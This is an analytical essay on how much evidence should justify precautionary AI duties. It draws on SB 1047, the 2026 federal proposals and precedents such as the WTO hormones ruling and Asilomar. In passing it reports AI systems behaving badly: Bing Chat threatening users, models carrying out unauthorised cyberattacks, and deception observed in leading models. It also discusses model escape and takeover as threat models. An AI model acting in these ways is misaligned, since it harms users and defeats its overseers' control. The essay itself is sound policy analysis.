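# How much evidence should justify precautionary duties against improbable AI catastrophes?

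## The question, the two duties and the terms

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or similarly serious damage, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Both chambers of the state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. No AI system had caused such a disaster. Much of the argument over the bill was therefore about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes a precautionary duty. A precautionary duty is a legal obligation that takes effect before anyone has observed or proved the harm it is meant to prevent.

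Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, put the objection about evidence most plainly in a letter of 7 August 2024 to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She cited only one paper for the first claim, and it was about openly released models. Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House told Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024).

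In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any state rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the amount of computation behind them, when smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. Wiener, in a statement published by the California State Senate, rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, under which large developers publish their safety frameworks and can report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

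The argument has since moved to Congress. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump, but Democrats who take over Congress in 2027 will have a chance to write binding rules (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Earlier in September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations of models before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

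One view is that only named threats can justify precautionary duties. A named threat is a danger described by its harm and the pathway that leads to it, such as a model coaching a novice through making a pathogen. Another view is that diffuse dangers can justify these duties too. Diffuse dangers have no single identified pathway, either because nobody knows the pathway yet or because the harm builds up from many small causes.

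### Testing and compute reporting

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It appeals to legislators in large part because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can examine what a model is able to do until some version of it exists.

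A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation) set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the training also had to cost more than $100 million. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they don't use machines at full speed.

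Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. Under SB 1047, the developer would have done most of this work. The bill required the company to write down, before training began, a testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model off. Before release, the company had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It had to keep those records while the model was available and for five years afterwards. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the company would have sent the state's Attorney General an annual statement signed by a senior officer. No official would have had to approve a release. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate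 Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) stressed to Lofgren that he had avoided licensing and pre-clearance, and was asking the largest laboratories for evaluations they had already promised to carry out.

In the federal proposals of 2026, the government does some of the examining itself. An executive order that Trump issued on 2 June directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this with a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would make access compulsory and give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological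 weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. "Testing before release" can therefore mean a company's own checks, a voluntary government review, or a compulsory review with the power to hold a model back. An argument that works for one may fail for another.

Compute reporting means that a developer or cluster owner tells a government about training runs or computing clusters above a set size. The government keeps the register and decides what to look at more closely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes registering a model from documenting the computing behind it, which covers how much a developer uses, which companies supply it and where the clusters are. The US Department of Commerce proposed a compute reporting policy under an executive order that President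 Biden signed in October 2023. Trump overturned the order in January 2025, which left the proposal in doubt.

An evidence-producing duty gives officials information but doesn't forbid anything by itself. A compute report gives them a project's size and location but not what the resulting model can do, and a test gives them some information on that, of varying quality. A restrictive duty forbids, delays or conditions an activity. SB 1047 contained both kinds, since it required testing and also banned release where the risk was unreasonable. Whether the evidence justified the bill is therefore at least two separate questions.

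### What an evidential standard consists of

The complaint that a rule lacks evidence is incomplete as it stands. An evidential standard has four parts:

- what must be shown;
- how strongly;
- by whom;
- for which measure.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. The draft specifies all the terms unusually clearly. To get an order stopping a model's release or use, the Department of Commerce must show a federal judge in Washington a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The draft also requires covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans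 and report major incidents, and these duties apply without anyone having to show anything about the particular model. In the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, a company is covered if it trains very large models and exceeds a threshold for AI revenue or research spending.

Suppose two legislators are considering when to stop a model's release. Both accept Anthropic's list of harms and "foreseeable and near-term" as the right strength, and they disagree only about who carries the burden of proof. One wants the Commerce Department to have to convince a judge that the risk exists, while the other wants the developer to have to convince the judge that it does not. If a model's test results are ambiguous, the first legislator's rule allows the release and the second's blocks it, even though the two may agree on how dangerous the model is. Ambiguous results are likely to be common when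 the science is immature, and the burden of proof then decides more cases than the evidence does.

The other parts can change too, even within one bill. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 contained a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The version that reached Newsom used the terms "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care" instead. The early wording is far more demanding, because a developer could easily be unable to exclude a capability and still have good grounds for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

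The final text also excluded harms that rest on information an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. It therefore addressed marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Showing that a model can recite textbook facts about a pathogen would have been weak evidence of that risk.

The most telling document on the choice of measure comes from the bill's opponents. On 19 August, after late amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight House Democrats, wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). In the same letter they welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements because these would make frontier systems and "their true risks" more visible. They read the evidence the same way for both provisions but reached different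 verdicts. Their position is coherent, but it means that nobody can cite their letter as an objection to reporting duties.

In the letter, Newsom did not say what evidence would have been enough to justify the rest of the bill. He did call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and on the day of the veto he announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other researchers would help the state with one, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). But he did not say which finding would lead to which rule. A commentary in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued at the time that anyone who asks for evidence-based policy should specify this through if-then commitments. These commitments put an evidential standard in writing before the evidence comes in. They require given protections if a model turns out to have a given capability. In the commentary's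 example, which comes from the analyst Holden Karnofsky, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice.

### Unspecified, unobserved, improbable, or of unknown probability

Critics of SB 1047 called the harms it addressed hypothetical, theoretical, speculative and science fiction, more or less interchangeably. Those words cover at least four separate complaints, and different kinds of evidence would answer them.

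A threat may be unspecified, meaning that nobody has said what the harm is or how it would come about. This complaint does not apply to most of SB 1047, whose definition of critical harm lists weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and grave crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Wiener made this point to Lofgren, saying that the bill dealt with tangible dangers such as novel pathogens and attacks that shut down the electric grid. But the complaint does apply to the definition's fourth and last item, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, because a developer cannot design a test for a harm that no one has described. Anthropic's draft has no such item among its grounds for blocking a release.

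A threat can be described in full detail and still be unobserved. The trade association NetChoice complained in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that there were "no real-world examples" of people misusing such models to cause mass casualties. This was true, and at the scale of a catastrophe it still seems to be. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion, though by then models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. But the complaint works poorly as a test for policy, because a precautionary duty is meant to prevent the disaster from ever being observed, as the commentary in Transformer points out and Newsom half concedes. A workable test has to accept evidence other than the disaster itself. Wiener offered some in 2024, when he cited experts who had tested models and reported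 that they were improving fast at tasks relevant to biological weapons. It was mostly expert opinion that had reached him through the press, but it was still evidence of capability, though not of harm.

Calling a threat improbable, however, is a positive claim about the world and needs its own support. In a statement quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that California was legislating on "science fiction fantasies" with more in common with *Blade Runner* than with reality. He gave no reason for thinking the probability low. Directly after its remark about real-world examples, NetChoice did offer a reason, citing research that concluded that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This is the right kind of argument because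 it is meant to show that a step in the pathway to catastrophe is missing. But it concerns the wrong pathway, since a person who uses a model to help build a weapon does not need the model to learn anything on its own.

Finally, a threat may have a probability that nobody knows. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, that this is true of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). They say estimates of its probability are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them against. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If they are right, neither his estimate nor an estimate of one in a million is meaningful. Critics therefore cannot consistently claim that the probability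 of a threat is both unknowable and tiny.

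## The demand that policy rest on named threats

People who make this demand hold that a government may impose a precautionary duty only against a named threat, so the duty's supporters must be able to describe both the harm and the pathway to it. This settles only one of the four parts of an evidential standard, namely what must be shown, although most of them have views on the other three too.

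### A ladder of specificity

People can describe a danger in more or less detail. A complete description would give:

1. the harm, or what the danger would damage and whom it would hurt;
2. the pathway, or the steps that lead from an AI system to the harm;
3. the actor who takes those steps, who might be a criminal, a government, a developer or a model acting without instructions;
4. the size of the damage, beyond what would have happened without AI;
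5. the likelihood of the harm over a stated period.

Two dangers that often come up in the debate sit at very different heights on this ladder.

| | A model helps a novice make a pathogen | AI erodes institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An outbreak of disease | Unclear which institutions, or what counts as erosion |
| Pathway | The novice plans, obtains materials, grows the agent and releases it, with advice from the model at some of these steps | Many candidates, from machine-written propaganda to officials who lean on AI advice |
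| Actor | A person without laboratory training | Nobody in particular |
| Size | A wide range, depending on the pathogen | No agreed measure |
| Likelihood | Disputed | Disputed, and hard even to define |

The claim about institutions can be made more specific, though. "Machine-written comments will swamp public consultations on new regulations" specifies an institution, a kind of damage and a pathway, and a researcher could count the comments. Some dangers are diffuse mainly because nobody has worked out these details yet.

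Describing a danger in more detail makes the claim easier to check, but it does not make the danger more probable. Each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so an outbreak started by a novice with a particular pathogen cannot be more likely than an outbreak started by anyone with any pathogen. Evidence of a risk can also come before a detailed explanation of its cause. By the 1950s epidemiologists had measured how far smoking raised the risk of lung cancer, though nobody could yet explain in detail how smoke turned a cell cancerous. A rule requiring a complete pathway would have excluded that evidence.

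### Who makes the demand, and how far they take it

Martin Casado takes this demand furthest. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules for computer systems only once it understands the marginal risks of AI. He thought discussion of those risks still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals.

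He defines marginal risk unusually, as a new class of risk that comes with a new technology and "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". This makes his test circular, because nobody can call a risk marginal in his sense without first deciding that it needs new policy, which is the decision the test was supposed to guide. The ordinary definition, which fits SB 1047's exclusion of publicly available information, doesn't have this problem.

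Casado says that leading academics had already proposed a focus on marginal risk. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), seventeen authors including Narayanan, did recommend this in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted researchers to compare AI with existing tools such as internet search engines, for risks ranging from scams to biosecurity. But their high bar for evidence applies only if policymakers pursue what they call "highly committal policy". They don't define the phrase, though it fits a ban on release much better than a duty to file a report. They also say that transparency requirements would help people analyse risks, that a registry of capable models might too, and that society needs laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities as an early warning. The article is therefore hard to read as an objection to duties to produce evidence.

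Casper and colleagues complain that the article's milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. The first milestone is a taxonomy of risks, and a large public one, the AI Risk Repository, existed before the article came out. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to Newsom's veto message too.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, uses a different criterion. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that regulators should concentrate on cases where AI lets people do harmful things that were previously impossible, or possible only for well-resourced groups. He calls this the "threshold breach" principle. In his view, it covers bioweapons in the hands of people with little scientific training and cyberattacks that find and exploit new weaknesses without human direction. He excludes misinformation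 and bias because he thinks existing law could handle them with modest changes.

Frazier's principle tests whether a threat is new, but a threat can be highly specific without being new, as when a faked video tricks a company into paying a false invoice. Frazier admits that it is unclear how his principle applies to privacy, where AI can infer a pregnancy or an illness that a person never disclosed. Some people would call that a new kind of intrusion and others a worse version of an old one. The larger difficulty is that many familiar harms could add up to something serious, and his principle would steer attention away from each of them. Frazier still wants mandatory security tests for systems that can operate autonomously.

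### Speculative risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an estimate of, say, 10% for nuclear war in the next decade, which more observation would probably not resolve because it reflects how unpredictable the future is.

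They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They think the argument that this could end in catastrophe relies on doubtful assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs, and its owners would shut it down or redesign it long before they gave it power over anything important. They accept that researchers have observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem.

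A danger can satisfy the demand for a named threat and still be speculative in this sense. YR4 was speculative even though astronomers could describe the object, the date and the odds, which put it at the top of the ladder.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group takes the Knight essay to imply that policymakers should set speculative risks aside, while noting that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend this. The group has two objections.

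The group first objects that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower quartile of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile 40%. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%, and in both cases a fact that nobody yet knows could decide the outcome. The group concedes that the AI case is harder, but only by degree.

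It also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the distinction held. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well outside China as inside it. The group thinks these commentators had become so uncertain about the danger that they acted as if they were certain of safety. The group admits that some scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, and asks only that people act on their best judgement at the time.

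The charge of incoherence is only partly right. The boundary is blurred, but there is a practical difference between dangers that research can settle before the harm arrives and those it cannot. The asteroid YR4 is a good guide to the first kind. Astronomers kept measuring it, and nobody launched a spacecraft to push it aside. On this reading, calling a risk speculative is a reason to collect evidence quickly and hold back expensive measures in the meantime, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend that governments make evidence-gathering a policy goal. That advice fails in cases like COVID-19, where infections were doubling every few days and the decisive evidence came too late to be of much use.

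### Four arguments for the demand

A regulator can aim at a named threat. This argument has three premises:

- A duty reduces a danger only by interrupting some step that leads to it.
- Nobody can choose which step to interrupt without knowing the pathway.
- A duty that interrupts nothing still costs money and slows useful work.

On this argument, a duty against an unnamed danger brings burdens and no benefit. Email fraud shows the argument's appeal. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Restricting the model is therefore a poor defence, and filtering incoming mail is a better one. Seeing this requires laying out the attack step by step.

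But the premise about knowing the pathway is too strong. Banks hold capital against losses from any cause, and a hospital's backup generator works no matter what cut the power. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to limit the damage from unforeseen shocks. A defender of the demand can reply that general protection has no natural stopping point, because there is always another shock to prepare for. That's true, so general measures are justified only if they are cheap or work against many dangers at once, but some will meet that test.

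Naming a threat doesn't settle who should bear the duty, either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real but say it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. Someone could describe the pathogen threat in full and still conclude that the duty belongs with suppliers of laboratory materials.

The case for testability is that a specific claim can turn out to be false. If someone says that a model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, researchers can compare novices who have the model with others who have only the internet. If they found no difference, that would count against the claim, and a legislature could then repeal any duty that rested on it. A duty based on the claim that something may go badly wrong might never end, because no finding could count against a claim that vague. Casado gives two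 examples of fears that people did check. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but by his account far more powerful models had been in use for years with minimal effects on security. People also feared that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he had not seen one meaningful instance.

These examples are weaker evidence about the future than Casado suggests. The GPT-2 episode counts against fears about GPT-2 and similar text generators, but later models can do much more. Casado wrote in December 2024, before models had carried out the unauthorised cyberattacks that Baker Botts mentioned. Past success can also mislead, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. And a duty can end without anyone refuting the danger behind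 it, because a legislature can give it an expiry date. The best reply is that legislators will still need some finding to justify renewing the duty, and an unnamed danger doesn't supply one. So anyone who proposes a duty against a diffuse danger should at least say in advance what findings would lead them to drop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument from legitimacy in their newsletter piece *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government must justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and that a justification fails if it rests on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the belief that AI threatens human extinction is one of these, and they support this by attacking probability estimates of extinction. They conclude that governments should not restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of that belief.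 Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which would require people and companies who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk. A named threat meets this test better because citizens can follow and judge each step that leads to the harm.

Applied strictly, however, the premise about reasonable rejection would rule out most laws, since reasonable people reject many of the beliefs on which governments act. It also seems to apply to inaction. A government that leaves developers alone is relying on the belief that the danger is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Those who would suffer in a catastrophe could ask for a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many liberals would agree that a state must justify its prohibitions in a way that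 it needn't justify what it permits. But this is a position in political morality that no discovery about AI could confirm or refute.

A reader who commented on the essay found another weakness. The authors say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but if forecasts in this area are as unreliable as the authors claim, that forecast is unreliable too.

The argument is also limited to restrictive duties. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and in the Knight essay they count better transparency among the "unconditionally helpful" measures. Naming a threat does not guarantee that citizens will accept the justification. SB 1047 named several threats, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, many scholars who opposed it still found the case for it unconvincing.

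The remaining argument is that authority to prevent unspecified dangers lets state power grow. When a law names the harm an official may act to prevent, a court can stop her from acting on anything else. Without a named harm, the court has no such limit to enforce, and governments seldom hand back powers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as training gets cheaper and more people can build capable models, a government that wants to control who builds them will need "increasingly draconian measures". Frazier adds that broad rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments that smaller ones can't.

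Yet named threats have also led to large expansions of state power. Terrorism was a clearly named threat when Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. Whatever the danger, legislatures can limit a power directly through budgets, expiry dates or a requirement that a judge approve its use. Casper and colleagues consider the worry that duties to document and report would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. Their reply doesn't fully answer the worry, since an agency with a register and a staff may look for more to do regardless of what the register contains. Even so, the argument for requiring named threats applies much more strongly to an open-ended power to block releases than to a report with fixed contents.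 It is a fair objection to the "other grave harms" clause in SB 1047.

### The hormones ruling

International trade law includes a version of this demand. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may choose how much protection they want from risks in food, but must base their measures on a risk assessment. The European Communities, a forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it did not rest on an adequate risk assessment.

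The Europeans had relied on scientific articles and on monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that this material showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones. But the scientists had not evaluated the risk at issue, which came from residues in the meat of cattle given the hormones to promote growth. The Appellate Body said the studies were relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand".

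The Europeans' claim was specific, naming a disease, a group of substances and a route into the body. Dr Lucier, an expert at the hearings, estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 people across the European Union, but still set the estimate aside because it did not come from studies of hormone residues in meat. A specific claim can therefore lack specific evidence, as when someone shows only that a model knows a great deal of virology. On the Appellate Body's reasoning, they would still have to show that the model helps a novice make something.

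In other respects the ruling requires less than Casado does. The Appellate Body set no minimum size of risk and allowed governments to act in good faith on a minority view from qualified scientists. It held that an assessment should consider risk in the world where people "live and work and die", and could therefore cover matters that no laboratory can measure, such as how inspectors test for misuse. It excluded outright only the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance harmless. It also corrected the lower panel on the burden of proof, holding that the complaining countries had to make an initial case against the ban. The treaty separately allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the Europeans had not invoked that provision.

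*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* criticises the requirement of strict specificity where a risk is low, because it can override a country's right to choose its own level of protection. The objection is serious because small effects are the hardest to detect, so a country that wants very little risk would need the most exact and expensive studies before it could act.

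The ruling did lead to better evidence. The European Commission (2016) reports that it launched 17 specific studies in response in early 1998. The ban stayed in force while the studies ran.

### Dangers that researchers have not looked for

If policymakers are to wait for good evidence of a named threat before acting, it matters how researchers choose what to study. Casper and colleagues argue that several biases affect this choice.

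Companies control much of the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, but subtler associations persist and are harder to detect. One review of safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, found that many mostly reflected models' general capabilities.

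It also matters who does the research. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they discussed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also point out that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers are entitled to know about these ties, though they don't make the article's argument unsound.

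These biases are a good reason not to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, but they don't establish that the true risk is higher than it looks, because there are biases in the other direction. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who already worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and that the AI safety community is an echo chamber. Both sets of claims may well be correct.

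Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is of limited use here because lung cancer from smoking was a named threat, with strong evidence behind it by 1965, the year of their main tobacco example. The industry demanded unreasonably strong proof of that threat. The tobacco case is therefore a reason not to set the bar too high, but it gives little guidance on whether a government should act on a danger that nobody can describe.

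A better illustration is their quotation from Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology. He said there had been no massive evidence of discrimination by AI systems and called regulation of it "a solution in search of a problem". Lofgren had cited discrimination as the harm with good evidence, unlike mass casualties. People who agree that regulation needs evidence can still disagree about which harms have enough of it.

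### Harms that build up

Some dangers may never have a single pathway that anyone can name. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is an open takeover by a system that people cannot control. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes her description of accumulative risk as "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats", including the erosion of economic and political structures. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in slow damage, but they think it is unlikely to threaten human existence and blame it more on ordinary commercial incentives than on attackers.

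*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes one mechanism in detail. (One of the colleagues, David Krueger, also wrote the paper on evidence-based policy with Casper.) The paper argues that one important reason economies, states and cultures serve human interests is that they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human audiences and creators. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage that came with them, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The losses can reinforce each other. For instance, a government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and may then do less to protect their place in the economy.

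This threat has a harm and a pathway, which puts it well above "AI erodes institutions" on the ladder. But it has no culprit, and nobody can yet say how likely it is. If a rule had regulators examine each AI system separately, they would probably find nothing wrong, because each one adds so little. Social media poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but regulators have been slow to act, and research into the harm remains contested because attribution is so hard. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually work out whether the vehicle was at fault.

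Someone who insists on named threats can reply that legislators have dealt with cumulative harms once scientists could explain how they accumulated. By the 1980s, for example, scientists could say which chemicals damaged the ozone layer and how, even though no single refrigerator did the damage. This suggests a reasonable compromise, in which supporters of a duty must offer a mechanism and something to measure but need not identify a culprit. For gradual disempowerment, the measure might be the share of income that goes to workers, or the share of government decisions that people still make.

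The compromise helps little with the duties at issue here, because testing and compute reporting each cover one project at a time and are unlikely to reveal a slow transfer of influence across an entire economy. If that danger justifies new duties, the natural ones concern how people use AI after its release.

### Class 9 accidents

American nuclear regulators decided in advance which dangers deserved attention. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued guidance that sorted reactor accidents into nine classes for environmental reviews. Class 9 contained chains of failures more severe than those the plant's safety systems had to withstand. The Commission accepted that such accidents could have severe consequences, but it judged them so improbable that licence applicants did not have to discuss them. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, kept the policy.

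On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff later classed the accident as Class 9. In June 1980 the Commission withdrew the policy and told its staff to include core-melt accidents in environmental reviews.

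Officials had excluded these accidents as improbable, so the case is not a pure test of the demand for named threats. But Class 9 was a leftover category that applicants could skip, so the reviews gave nobody a reason to work out which chains of failures it contained. Regulators had concentrated on one precisely specified accident, the sudden rupture of a large pipe. A 1975 study sponsored by the Commission had already found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown, but these fell outside the accidents that regulators had chosen to plan for.

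The accident at Three Mile Island counts in favour of planning for named threats. Engineers had designed the containment building with the rupture of a large pipe in mind, but it also kept most of the radioactive material inside during this accident, which was of a kind that regulators had left aside.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a vague hazard in 1974, when they had just learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July of that year, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the signatories feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. They acknowledged that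 they had few data and were acting on a judgement about potential risk. In terms of the ladder, they could outline a harm and a pathway but had no idea how large or likely the harm was.

In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that most of the work resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments.

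In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause epidemics. Researchers also carried out a version of the feared experiment in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The Institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

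This counts against the claim that a precaution based on a vague danger can never end. It also partly supports the argument about testability. The biologists could not test the fear that something bad might happen until they turned it into narrower questions, such as whether a given strain could survive in the gut. The answers to those questions made it possible to loosen the rules. The precaution came first and gave scientists time to work out the specific claims. However, laboratories lost time and money. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard the whole effort as a mistake.

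Precautions don't always loosen in this way; the European ban on hormone-treated meat, for example, is still in force. One likely reason for the difference is that the biologists had a stronger motive to find out whether the danger was real. They were eager to get on with their experiments, while the European Commission was defending an existing ban in a trade dispute. The biologists' guidelines also came with an advisory committee that could propose changes as results arrived.

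## How plausible a threat must be before precaution applies

The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 could outline a possible harm but had hardly any data on it. Whether that was enough to justify the pause depends on how strong the evidence for a threat must be before anyone acts on it. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly argued about this in debates over the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may, or must, guard against serious harm before science has established it. Treaties, statutes and academic papers contain many versions of the principle, which differ a good deal in how much evidence they require.

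### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about the threat of that damage, and a remedy. Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, turns this into a formula, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, we should use a remedy more potent than R. Specifying E, T and R gives most of an evidential standard, and all that remains is to specify who must produce the evidence.

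The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But it sets no minimum level of evidence, and full certainty is lacking both for threats with strong evidence and for threats with almost none.

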